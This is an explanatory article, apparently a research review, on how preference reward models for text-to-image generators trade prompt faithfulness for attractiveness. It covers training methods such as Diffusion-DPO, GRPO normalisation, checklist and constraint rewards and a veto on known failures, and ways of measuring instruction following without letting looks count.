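|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, meets every requirement | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.00 | −0.65 |
| Fairly attractive, fails one | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.30 | +0.13 |
| Dull, fails two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.85 | −1.05 |
| Striking, fails two | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.85 | +1.57 |

Training on this group makes the striking picture more likely and the only complete picture less likely, even though the reward includes some credit for faithfulness.

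Over-optimisation, which researchers often call reward hacking, means training against a reward until its score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that the reward and a separate measure of preference rise together at first, but with longer training the separate measure stalls or declines. In that project, the generator began adding people to scenes that didn't call for them, and drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a realistic one.

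To limit such drift, Liu and colleagues penalise the generator for moving away from its original version. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When they trained on PickScore without this penalty, image quality did not decline, but the images lost variety.

The same method can also teach a generator to follow prompts, if the reward measures that. For prompts that specify a number of objects, Liu and colleagues used the reward

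$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{generated}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

so five tulips instead of three would earn 1/3. With this and similar rewards for colours and positions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 63% to 95% on GenEval, while measures of image quality hardly changed. GenEval's prompts are short and follow templates, so this doesn't show that the model would follow a long request as well.

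### Early preference training

The first attempts to train generators on human preferences seemed to improve both how images looked and how well they matched the prompt. *ImageReward* introduced ReFL, which fine-tunes a generator directly on the reward model's score. Another early method, Diffusion-DPO, trains on people's votes without a reward model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arena as Offline Reward*, explain how Diffusion-DPO works. The training program adds noise to the image a rater chose and to the one the rater rejected. The generator predicts the noise in each, and the program compares its errors with those of a frozen copy of the original generator. If δ is the reduction in squared error compared with the frozen copy, the loss is

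$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(k\,(\delta_{\text{chosen}} - \delta_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where *k* sets the strength of the training. The loss falls when the generator improves more on the chosen image than on the rejected one. As with a reward model, it contains no information about why the rater chose that image.

Liu and colleagues credit these early methods, as a group, with improving both aesthetics and agreement with the prompt. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion XL's CLIP score rose after Diffusion-DPO on all three sets of prompts tested, for example from 0.361 to 0.372 on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The model's aesthetic score was unchanged on the Pick-a-Pic prompts and rose slightly on the other two sets.

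Part of the reason may be that Pick-a-Pic, which researchers commonly use with Diffusion-DPO, collected votes from users on images made from their own prompts. The generators were also weak enough to have room to improve on everything at once. But CLIP is poor at checking counts and positions, so it could have missed a decline in how well the images matched such details.

Over-optimisation appeared in some early work. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generators trained with ReFL or a similar method, DRaFT, often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise.

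Li and colleagues' method, ArenaPO, adds an estimate of how much better the chosen image was. The estimate depends partly on how often each image's generator wins across the dataset, so a win by a generally successful generator counts as a larger gap. If that generator wins mostly on looks, the estimate will also reflect looks. Li and colleagues tested ArenaPO mainly with preference scores, which wouldn't reveal a loss of faithfulness to the prompt.

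### Training on one reward at a time

Ban and colleagues, whose June 2026 benchmark compared arena ranks with checklist scores, also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 prompts from Arena users, using one reward at a time for 1,000 steps. Every 50 steps, they measured faithfulness on 1,000 other prompts with the same kind of checklist.

Training on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33% and cut faithfulness by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% but raised neither HPSv3 nor PickScore. The trade-off was much smaller with a different generator, FLUX.1-dev. Training it on PickScore alone cut faithfulness by 1.1%, and training it on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% while lowering PickScore by 2.5%.

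The 14% fall is the most striking of these results, but it isn't typical. Ban and colleagues also tested the trained generators on their benchmark of very hard prompts, and the table shows the generators' checklist scores. The "four rewards" are HPSv3, PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores both an image's looks and its match to the prompt.

| Reward used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
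|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| Four rewards together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore and checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Of the eight generators trained without the checklist, five scored above their base model and three below, though some of the differences are tiny. Training with HPSv3 made Stable Diffusion much less faithful to prompts and FLUX slightly more faithful. It is hard to say why, because the two sets of runs differed in many ways. The penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't explain the difference, because only the Stable Diffusion runs included one, and it should have limited their loss.

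Training with PickScore made FLUX slightly less faithful to ordinary prompts and slightly more faithful to hard ones, so it probably made little difference in either case. Preference training can make a generator follow prompts less well, but how much depends on the reward and the generator.

### Results from other groups

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University, Tencent and other Chinese institutions. The team trained FLUX.1-dev on several rewards with the Flow-GRPO method, then tested prompt following with their own UniGenBench, which is scored by a Google model, and the older T2I-CompBench. The indented rows show some of the separate skills in each test.

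| Test | Base model | HPSv2 | HPSv2 and CLIP | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.3 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| – Requested style | 83.9 | 75.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| T2I-CompBench, overall | 48.2 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| – Counting | 61.9 | 56.3 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| – Position (left, right, above, below) | 28.0 | 22.1 | 26.9 | 28.9 |
| – Texture | 62.7 | 66.1 | 64.2 | 67.4 |

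Training on HPSv2 alone lowered both overall scores, while three separate measures of image quality rose. The losses were largest on counts and positions, as we would expect. HPSv2 learned from annotators who had to put beauty first, and in Su and colleagues' test its accuracy on both was close to chance. It therefore gives a generator almost no reward for drawing exactly three tulips when the prompt asks for three. Textures, which affect how an image looks, improved.

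However, training on UnifiedReward raised both scores, so training on a learned reward doesn't have to reduce faithfulness. It also gradually made the images unnaturally dark, while training on HPSv2 made images oversaturated.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trade-off in Janus-Pro, a different type of generator. Training it on HPS, the family of reward models that includes HPSv2, raised its aesthetic scores but lowered its scores for objects and prompt match. After about 1,200 steps, its scores began to collapse. But the result depends on the test, because the same training raised the score for consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30 on WISE, a separate benchmark. Hong and one of her co-authors also worked on Ban and colleagues' paper, so this is a weaker replication than the one from Wang's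 group.

Training on rewards for prompt match also produced simpler, object-centred scenes and lowered the aesthetic scores. None of the rewards that Hong and colleagues tried prevented structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. In 202 pairs of images, one with such a fault and one without, HPS scored the image without the fault higher in only 108. A generator trained on HPS can therefore get worse at drawing, even though HPS is meant to reward good pictures.

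### Small differences in score

Wang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the formula for the advantage. Images from the same prompt often get nearly identical scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the differences look large. Scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would.

This could favour looks even if the reward model gives faithful pictures higher scores. If all four bicycle pictures meet every requirement, their scores differ only because of lighting, colour and the reward model's quirks, and the formula gives those differences full weight. Training then pushes the generator strongly towards richer colours, even though no picture in the group was much better than another.

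Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This raised the UniGenBench score from 61.3 to 69.5 and the T2I-CompBench score from 48.2 to 51.9, with no loss of image quality. The UniGenBench gain may be somewhat inflated, because the same process generated the training prompts and the benchmark's prompts. The comparison model also differed from the models used for scoring, so the improvement may not come entirely from win rates.

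### Adding a reward for faithfulness

If a preference reward gives too little weight to the prompt, an obvious remedy is to add a reward for faithfulness, but the two rewards use different scales. In the bicycle example, the preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.38 and the checklist scores 0.17, so if we simply add them, the preference reward has more than twice the influence.

Ban and colleagues therefore calculate a separate advantage for each reward and add those instead:

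$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}$$

The next table compares the two approaches for the same four pictures.

| Picture | Advantage if the scores are added first | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, meets every requirement | 0.00 | +0.85 |
| Fairly attractive, fails one | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| Dull, fails two | −1.53 | −1.95 |
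| Striking, fails two | +1.25 | +0.66 |

With separate normalisation, the complete picture gets the strongest push. The striking picture still gets a positive one, because its looks count for something.

On FLUX.1-dev, training on PickScore and the checklist in this way raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. PickScore values lie close together, so a 3.5% gain is larger than it sounds. In Wang and colleagues' results, their best version averaged only 2.7% higher than the base model (23.02 compared with 22.42). Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8%, less than training on both, so the two goals don't always conflict.

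Separate normalisation doesn't necessarily favour faithfulness, though. When Ban and colleagues compared it with a plain sum on Stable Diffusion, an automated judge preferred the images from separate normalisation overall in 51.3% of comparisons, a margin that chance could explain. On faithfulness, the plain sum won 57.2% of the time, probably because PickScore values vary less within a group than checklist scores do. That would give the checklist more influence in a plain sum, the reverse of the bicycle example. Normalisation stops the scores' units from affecting the balance between them, but developers still have to decide how much weight each score gets.

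*Multi-GRPO* (2025) also calculates a separate advantage for each reward, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) trains with one reward model for aesthetics and another for prompt match. Adding more preference rewards seems to help less. On Stable Diffusion, the automated judge preferred images from the generator trained on four rewards to those from the base model only 38.2% of the time. Ban and colleagues think that the four rewards share a bias towards looks, and that adding them together strengthens it.

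### Did people prefer the more faithful generator?

To check the automated judge, Ban and colleagues collected 1,899 human votes on images from the Stable Diffusion models. Each vote compared the generator trained on both PickScore and the checklist against one of six other generators.

| Opponent | Votes | Share won by the combined generator |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 760 | 55.9% |
| Trained on PickScore | 274 | 56.2% |
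| Trained on HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuned on its own best images | 211 | 64.9% |
| Trained on four rewards | 242 | 70.2% |
| Trained on ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% |

The comparison with the PickScore generator is the most informative because both generators were trained on PickScore, but only one was also trained on the checklist. People preferred the one trained on both. This is evidence that voters reward faithfulness, but not strong evidence, because with 274 votes the true share who prefer that generator could be anywhere from about 50% to 62%.

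The two generators' images may also have differed in attractiveness. Ban and colleagues report separate results for faithfulness and aesthetics, but their aesthetics figure comes from the automated judge's overall score, which also covers prompt match, so we can't use it to tell whether the images were equally attractive. To attribute the votes to faithfulness alone, we would need pairs of similarly attractive images.

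Omissions probably explain little of the lopsided result against ImageReward. That generator passed about as many checklist questions as the base model, and Ban and colleagues suggest that its images had visible faults. So a generator trained on a model of human preferences can make images that people strongly dislike.

### Training on five million arena votes

The older reward models may have learned from too few votes, or from votes on outdated images. Ban, Hsu and colleagues tested this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), with a reward model trained on about 5 million Arena votes covering more than 100 generators. They used the reward model to train two stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, with a method that also favours images scoring above their group's average.

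Two automated judges then compared each trained generator with its base model on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. The table shows how often the trained version won, so a win rate below 50% means training made the generator worse overall.

| Rewards used in training | FLUX.2-dev, Gemini 3.5 Flash | FLUX.2-dev, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ideogram 4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
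| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

(All the Ideogram runs also included a reward for correct lettering, because training could badly damage the model's ability to draw text.)

The preference reward, trained on 5 million votes, didn't improve either generator when used alone. Gemini rated the looks of FLUX.2-dev's images at least as good as the base model's throughout training, but their faithfulness to the prompt fell below the base model's and kept falling. The votes still helped when the preference reward was combined with the other rewards. With the full set of rewards, the win rate was 53.7% when the preference reward model was trained on 10,000 votes and 64.2% when it was trained on all of them.

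Training FLUX.2-dev for faithfulness alone gave even worse results. The images had washed-out detail and sometimes lacked the requested style or scenery, so the checklist reward didn't keep the model faithful to everything in the prompt. According to both judges, training for faithfulness alone was no more of an improvement than training for looks alone.

The judges disagree about whether training Ideogram 4 on preference and faithfulness together made it better than its base model. With the arena reward, Gemini rated it worse and GPT-5.4 rated it better. With PickScore instead, Gemini rated it better (a 52.4% win rate) and GPT-5.4 rated it worse (45.1%). But adding faithfulness to preference raised the win rate according to both judges, for both generators and with both preference rewards.

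The benefit of adding faithfulness depends on the prompts. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, which Ban and colleagues describe as generally simpler, FLUX.2-dev won 52.7% of comparisons after preference training and 55.6% with faithfulness added. That gap is about 3 points, compared with about 8 on Arena's prompts. The weaknesses of a generator trained only on preferences may therefore become noticeable only on demanding prompts.

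### When extra details are welcome

Training on preference and faithfulness together introduced a new error, in which the generator added things the prompt had ruled out. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A checklist that covers only whether the requested things are present doesn't penalise additions, and a solid horse is easier to recognise than one made of steam.

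The constraint reward in the last row of the table addresses this with another set of yes/no questions, such as whether the background is plain or whether the image is free of prominent objects that nobody requested. Applying it to every prompt would penalise additions that users might enjoy. Ban and colleagues therefore had a language model sort the prompts into three groups:

- strict, where the user has closed off additions, as in "top down pixel trader space ship with no background"
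- neutral, where the prompt gives some detail but doesn't rule out more
- open, where a short prompt invites invention, as in "cat in red moccasins"

The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, which made up about 31% of the training set. When the researchers applied it to all prompts, FLUX.2-dev's win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%, and some backgrounds turned flat white. Two of the researchers sorted 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

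This puts the defence of beauty into practice. Mist around the bicycle is a bonus if the prompt leaves the scene open, but a mistake if the prompt includes "plain white background, nothing else". The missing sign is a mistake either way, and the faithfulness reward always applies.

### A veto on known tricks

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 cases in which the trained FLUX.2-dev did badly and found two recurring failures. The model added unrequested garbled text, such as strings of nonsense letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when prompted for another style. Given a prompt for a scene in the style of Elsa Beskow's storybook illustrations, the base model kept the style, but the trained model made the scene look more like a photograph.

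A vision-language judge can detect both garbled text and unwanted photorealism. It needs only the new image to detect garbled text. To check for unwanted photorealism, it compares the new image with one that the base model made from the same prompt. This check applies only when the user wanted a style other than photorealism.

Ban and colleagues use these detectors as a veto on the preference reward. If *z* is an image's normalised preference reward and *v* is 1 when a detector finds a failure and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

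$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

A striking bicycle picture with a sign full of gibberish would have its preference reward cut from +1.57 to 0. A picture with a preference reward of −0.65 would keep that score, and its faithfulness reward wouldn't change either. Passing the test adds no reward, so the generator can't raise its reward just by getting better at satisfying the detectors. When the researchers instead added a reward for passing, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

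The veto didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without it, but it raised the share of wins due to faithfulness from 9% to 16% and the share due to clean lettering from 3% to 9%. Averaging the changes that training had made to the two versions produced a generator that won 66.0% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.2% according to GPT-5.4.

The veto, like the correction for attractive faces, works only against failures that someone has already noticed. The next reward model may have different weaknesses, as the dark images from UnifiedReward and the anime style in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* suggest.

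### The live test

The researchers also entered the trained generators on Arena. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 points to 1190 after training with the preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards, and to 1202 in the final, averaged version. The 69-point gain means winning about 60% of votes against the base model, which falls between the two automated judges' estimates. This gain is well outside the scores' margins of error of 13 or 14 points, but the 12-point difference between the two trained versions could be luck. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, from 1204 to 1224.

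Real users liked the trained generators better, but these votes don't show whether better faithfulness was the reason, because Ban and colleagues didn't enter a version trained only on preferences. Such a version might also have gained points, since its reward model had learned from votes on the same site and could have predicted Arena voters' preferences better than Gemini or GPT-5.4. It might instead have lost points if voters noticed the omissions and garbled text.

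The win rates that compare different rewards all come from automated judges, and each training run used a single random seed, so a repeat could give somewhat different results. For every FLUX.2-dev run, the researchers saved five versions and reported the one that did best on the test prompts, which makes each figure a little too high. This applies to all the rewards alike, so it probably doesn't explain why the combinations did so much better than preference alone.

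To find out how much of the 69 points came from following the prompt, researchers could enter the preference-only generator on Arena alongside the combined one and run the checklist on the images that people voted on.

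## How can instruction following be measured so that looks do not count?

Researchers can use a checklist to measure how closely an image follows its prompt, without asking anyone which image is better. They can also ask raters to judge prompt following separately from looks, have people describe an image before they read the prompt, or adjust arena votes to account for beauty. The best choice depends on whether striking images win because raters deliberately trade accuracy for looks, because of halo effects, or because raters overlook details.

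### Asking about the prompt separately

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, collected more than 2 million votes on images that four models made from 282 prompts. Both work for Rapidata, which sells this kind of annotation, and the paper promotes its service. About 144,000 people voted through mobile apps, in short sessions that each used one of three questions:

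- preference: "Which image do you prefer?"
- coherence: which image is more plausible and has fewer odd-looking things?
- alignment: "Which image better reflects the caption above them?"

Only people who were asked the alignment question saw the prompt, so those voting on preference couldn't tell when a requested sign was missing. The table shows each model's Bradley–Terry score. The scores for each question add up to 100, and a model's chance of beating another is its score divided by the sum of both scores.

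| Model | Preference | Coherence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL·E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| Midjourney | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

Preference votes and alignment votes rank the models in the same order, but the gaps differ. Flux.1 leads DALL·E 3 by 37 Elo points on preference and only 4 on alignment, which means it should win 55% of preference votes and 51% of alignment votes. Raters judging alignment therefore did more than choose the prettier picture again.

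The matching order doesn't show that raters judged alignment independently of looks. A halo effect would make the two rankings similar, but they would also be similar if the models that made more attractive images were better at following prompts. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would also match one time in 24. Separate sessions stop people from giving the same answer to both questions out of habit, but people still see how attractive the images are when they judge alignment.

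The data could support a better test, because each pair of images received 26 votes on each question. Researchers could select pairs that are equally faithful according to a checklist, then count how often the image with more preference votes also received more alignment votes. Without a halo effect, this should happen about half the time.

Stable Diffusion's last place is doubtful because an error spoiled its images for 19 prompts. If the model lost every vote on those prompts, its win rate would fall by about three points, roughly the gap between its win rate against Midjourney and 50% on both preference and alignment. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, however, consider the error's effect negligible.

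Asking raters about looks and instruction following separately works well against deliberate trade-offs but less well against halo effects. In the study of faces, asking about fidelity reduced the influence of attractiveness without removing it. Separate questions also do little to keep raters from overlooking details, especially when they work quickly. A session with two alignment tasks took about 15 seconds, including reading the prompts, which is too short to check a long list of requirements. The scores that ByteDance's experts gave for beauty and prompt following were nearly unrelated, which suggests that training may help with both problems.

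### Turning the prompt into a checklist

*TIFA* (2023) automated the checklist. One model turns a prompt into questions with known answers, and another answers them from the image. The benchmark has 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions.

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found several faults in this kind of checklist. A question such as "Is there a blue motorcycle?" covers two facts, so a "no" doesn't show which one is wrong. Duplicate questions count the same part of the prompt twice. Models also contradicted themselves, answering that there was no motorcycle and then that it was blue.

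Cho and colleagues had a language model break the prompt into single facts, turn each fact into a question, and record which questions depend on others. For example, if the image has no motorcycle, the program skips the question about the motorcycle's colour. In a check of 30 prompts, 96.5% of the questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% for *TIFA*, and 97.5% weren't duplicates, compared with 65.4% for *TIFA*.

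Ban and colleagues use the same idea in their benchmark of hard Arena prompts, but they count the skipped questions as failures. The score for question *q* is

$$y_q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any question it depends on has failed} \\ 1 & \text{if none has failed and the answer is yes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the image's checklist score is the average over all the questions.

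Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle in front of a fence, with a black cat to its left", and the generator draws a black dog instead of the cat but gets everything else right. A judge might answer the last two questions below by looking at the dog.

| Question | Depends on | Judge's answer | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a bicycle? | – | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Is the bicycle red? | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
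| 3. Is there a fence? | – | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Is there a cat? | – | No | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Is the cat black? | 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Is the cat to the left of the bicycle? | 1 and 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| **Checklist score** | | | **0.83** | **0.50** |

A picture with a ginger cat in the right place would score 0.83 with or without the rule. Without the rule, the picture with no cat would get the same score. Leaving questions 5 and 6 out of the average would only lower the no-cat picture's score to 0.75, which is still too high.

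The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. In one of Ban and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3 Flash found a peepal tree in the image when asked the questions one at a time, but not when asked all 33 together. That one changed answer automatically failed three more questions, about the tree's leaves, its bark and the sunlight coming through it.

Some evidence suggests that the rule helps in training. Ban and colleagues trained one generator on checklist scores that used the rule and another on scores that didn't. An automated judge preferred the first generator in 54.2% of comparisons, but in only 52.5% when judging faithfulness alone. Writing new questions for each prompt seems to matter more. The first generator won 62.1% of faithfulness comparisons against one trained with the same 15 general questions for every prompt. The faithfulness figures are rough because a program extracted them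 from the judge's written reasoning and couldn't interpret 30% to 40% of the verdicts.

### How accurate are the answers?

The share of failed requirements that a judge catches is more informative than its overall accuracy. In Ban and colleagues' test on 100 images, the best judge agreed with the human annotator 93% of the time, but a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed 70% of the time, because the human answered "yes" to 1,268 of the 1,810 questions. A weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, passed about half of the requirements that the human had marked as failed, yet its overall accuracy was only about 5 percentage points below the best judge's.

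At 93% accuracy and about 18 questions per image, a judge gets roughly one answer wrong per image. These errors should largely even out over hundreds of prompts unless the judge favours certain kinds of image. Ban and colleagues didn't test whether the judge made more mistakes on striking images than on plain ones, which they could easily check by having people rate the beauty of the 100 images. They also used only one annotator, so some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

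The questions can also be wrong. Wiles and colleagues describe a prompt that ruled out cars. The question generator asked whether there were cars, so images that correctly left them out lost marks. The researchers also improved an automatic checklist based on *TIFA* by covering more of the prompt, allowing for uncertain answers and discarding questions that the prompt didn't support. On one set of prompts, the checklist's correlation with human ratings of prompt match rose from 0.32 to 0.51, and discarding unsupported questions accounted for almost half of the gain.

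Scores also depend on the set of questions used. Using GPT-5.4's version of the questions for Ban and colleagues' benchmark lowered every system's score by 0.05 to 0.09 but hardly changed the ranking. The two versions agreed less well on individual prompts, with an average correlation of 0.67 between the systems' scores. Checklists are therefore more reliable for ranking models over many prompts than for choosing between two pictures.

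Looks can still affect a checklist score when the prompt includes them as requirements. The peepal tree prompt also included "high detail, 8k resolution", so its checklist had questions about fine detail, resolution and warm lighting. A striking image earns these points legitimately, since the user asked for those qualities. But researchers who want to know whether a model gets objects, counts and positions right should report the scores for those separately.

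### Catching what nobody asked for

A checklist that covers only what the prompt requests can also reward clutter, such as the solid toy horse in the scene whose toys should have been made of steam. Ban and colleagues counter this with constraint questions. For a strict prompt, they include a question for each thing the prompt rules out, checks on the background and style, and a general question about prominent additions that nobody requested.

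The measured benefit of adding these questions to training depends on which of the two automated judges is used. With the preference reward trained on Arena votes, the gain was larger when Gemini was the judge. With PickScore as the reward, adding the questions raised FLUX.2-dev's win rate over its base model by 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 points under GPT-5.4. These win rates measure overall preference, not whether the answers about unwanted content were right.

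The general question is also the one most open to a halo effect. The question of how many tulips are in the basket has a right answer, but a judge who likes the mist could decide that it isn't "prominent". More specific questions would help, though nobody can predict everything a generator might add.

Checklists partly address all three causes because they don't rely on preferences, they replace one loose judgment with many narrow ones, and they direct attention to each requirement. Their main weakness is that every question counts equally, even though a user may care much more about the word on the sign than about the colour of the fence.

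### Describing the image before seeing the prompt

People who have read the prompt know what they are supposed to see. Surge AI, another company that sells annotation, tried to remove this hint by asking workers to guess the prompts behind images that Google's Imagen had made from five unusual requests. In one picture, an astronaut held a fox that was supposed to be wearing lipstick, but none of the published guesses mentioned the lipstick. Nobody recognised the factory or the cathedral in two other pictures. A raven should have been on a robot's shoulder, but everyone who described it put it on the robot's head.

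Ten workers also judged the images with the prompts in front of them. Nine accepted one of the images for the factory prompt, although the people guessing had thought the setting was a stage or a countertop. The prompt may have helped raters recognise a vague background correctly, or led them to see a factory that wasn't there. The raters and the guessers may also have seen different images from the same prompt. The raters rejected the lipstick image even though they knew the prompt.

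This was an informal exercise without scores, and Surge AI published only a sample of the guesses, so it is weak evidence that the method works. In principle, describing the image first should reduce halo effects, because raters can't credit a beautiful picture with matching a prompt they haven't read. But raters may overlook details that are in the image. Someone describing the striking bicycle may write about the mist and never mention the tulips. A follow-up question such as "How many tulips are in the basket?" would help without revealing that the right answer is three.

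For lettering, software can do something similar. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, warn that vision-language models often approve misspelt text. When training Ideogram 4, Ban and colleagues therefore had a model transcribe all the visible text without seeing the prompt. A program then compared the transcription with each requested phrase:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{exact match} + 0.3 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times \text{share of tokens found}$$

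A sign that reads OPEN would score 1. If it read OPEM, it would score 0 for the exact match and for the tokens found, but its similarity of 0.75 would bring its total to about 0.23.

### Adjusting votes for beauty

The methods so far all require new judgments about the prompt. An arena could instead keep its existing votes and correct them statistically, as Arena does for length and formatting in text. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes that correction as estimating what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. For images, the arena would estimate what they would prefer if both pictures were equally beautiful. If *b* is an image's rated beauty and *s* is a model's score, the arena would add *γ*(*b_A* − *b_B*) to *s_A* − *s_B* in the Bradley–Terry formula, fit *γ* and the scores to the votes, and rank models by *s* alone.

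In the earlier example of a less faithful model that leads an arena, beauty raised model A's score by 0.8 and two missed requirements lowered it by 0.5, so it led by 52 Elo points. A perfect adjustment for beauty would remove the 0.8. Model A would then trail by 87 points and win 38% of votes.

Adjusting for beauty removes the effects of deliberate trade-offs and halo effects together, because both make beautiful images win more votes. It can't correct for requirements that voters overlook. If voters check only a fifth of the requirements, differences in faithfulness have only a fifth of their full effect on the votes, even after the adjustment.

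To estimate *γ*, the arena needs to separate the appeal of beauty from the other strengths of models that make beautiful images. Zilinskas and colleagues handle the same problem in text by giving each model its own coefficient, which accounts for stable differences between models. With images, the estimate would then come mainly from cases in which a model's picture is prettier or plainer than usual for that model. In some analyses, they also cap extreme style differences so that a few unusual votes don't dominate the estimate.

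No image arena seems to publish a ranking adjusted for beauty. A model could supply the beauty ratings needed for the adjustment. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), for example, uses a model that scores aesthetic quality on a 100-point scale, separately from its other measures, and treats two images as tied when they are less than 3.5 points apart. But any bias in the model's ratings would carry over into the adjusted ranking.

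The adjustment would also remove some things that it should keep:

- **Beauty that the prompt requested.** A model that delivers the misty morning in the prompt would lose credit for it, while one that draws an ugly picture on request would get a bonus.
- **Accuracy that also affects looks.** A cat that has merged with the fence is both ugly and wrong. If it gets a low beauty rating, the adjustment excuses part of the error.
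- **Credit for following the prompt**, if raters find faithful pictures more beautiful. Hiding the prompt from them, as Rapidata did for its preference question, would avoid this.

Even after the adjustment, the ranking reflects not only faithfulness but everything else that wins votes, such as originality or a pleasant choice of subject, so it works best alongside a checklist. If a model falls in the adjusted ranking and also has a low checklist score, voters probably overlooked its omissions because its outputs looked good.

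### Benchmarks designed with professionals

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, worked with artists to divide image quality into 56 facets under five headings: quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, real-world fidelity (whether an image gets physical, cultural and factual details right) and creative generation. Eighty annotators from art academies labelled images blind, with at least three reviews per image. A model trained on their labels then scored 18 generators on 1,000 prompts. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with the experts'.

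The facets show where a generator fails. Even the best generators scored below 44 out of 100 on physical logic, anatomy, animals and contact between objects. But the benchmark also combines everything into one overall score, in which good looks can again make up for a missed instruction, so the alignment score is a better measure of instruction following.

The correlation of 0.92 shows that the trained judge ranks generators much as experts do, but the experts' alignment scores could still reflect halo effects. If the same expert scored an image's beauty and its alignment, one score could have influenced the other, and the judge would have learned the same bias. The benchmark also comes from Alibaba and ranks the company's own Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, using a judge built on a Qwen model. Alibaba's generator came fifth, so there is no sign of strong favouritism, but a mild bias would be hard to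 detect.

Liang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, measure each quality differently. They use questions and step-by-step reasoning to judge how well an image matches its prompt, comparison with reference images to judge aesthetics, and text-recognition software together with vision-language models to check lettering. This makes a single overall impression of an image less likely to influence all its scores. About a fifth of the general English prompts also test whether a model leaves out what the prompt excludes, which a checklist of requested objects would not test.

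### Cost and reliability

The next table compares the methods. The agreement figures for human raters are Krippendorff's alpha from Wiles and colleagues, who tested all of these formats on prompt match. The time per image for a human checklist is an estimate that assumes five seconds for each of 18 questions.

| Method | Deliberate trade-offs | Halo effects | Overlooked details | Agreement | Human time |
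|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side question about the prompt | Removes | Reduces a little | Little help | 0.45–0.49 on average | About 8 seconds per pair |
| Rating scale for prompt match | Removes | Reduces a little | Little help | 0.36–0.78 | About 18 seconds |
| Checklist, human raters | Removes | Probably reduces | Catches most | 0.57–0.75 | About 90 seconds |
| Checklist, automated judge | Removes | Untested for striking scenes | Catches most | 93% with one human | Only for spot checks |
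| Description before the prompt | Removes | Probably reduces | Catches some | Not measured | Probably the longest |
| Votes adjusted for beauty | Removes, if beauty ratings are good | Removes, on the same condition | No help | Depends on the votes | Beauty ratings for each image |

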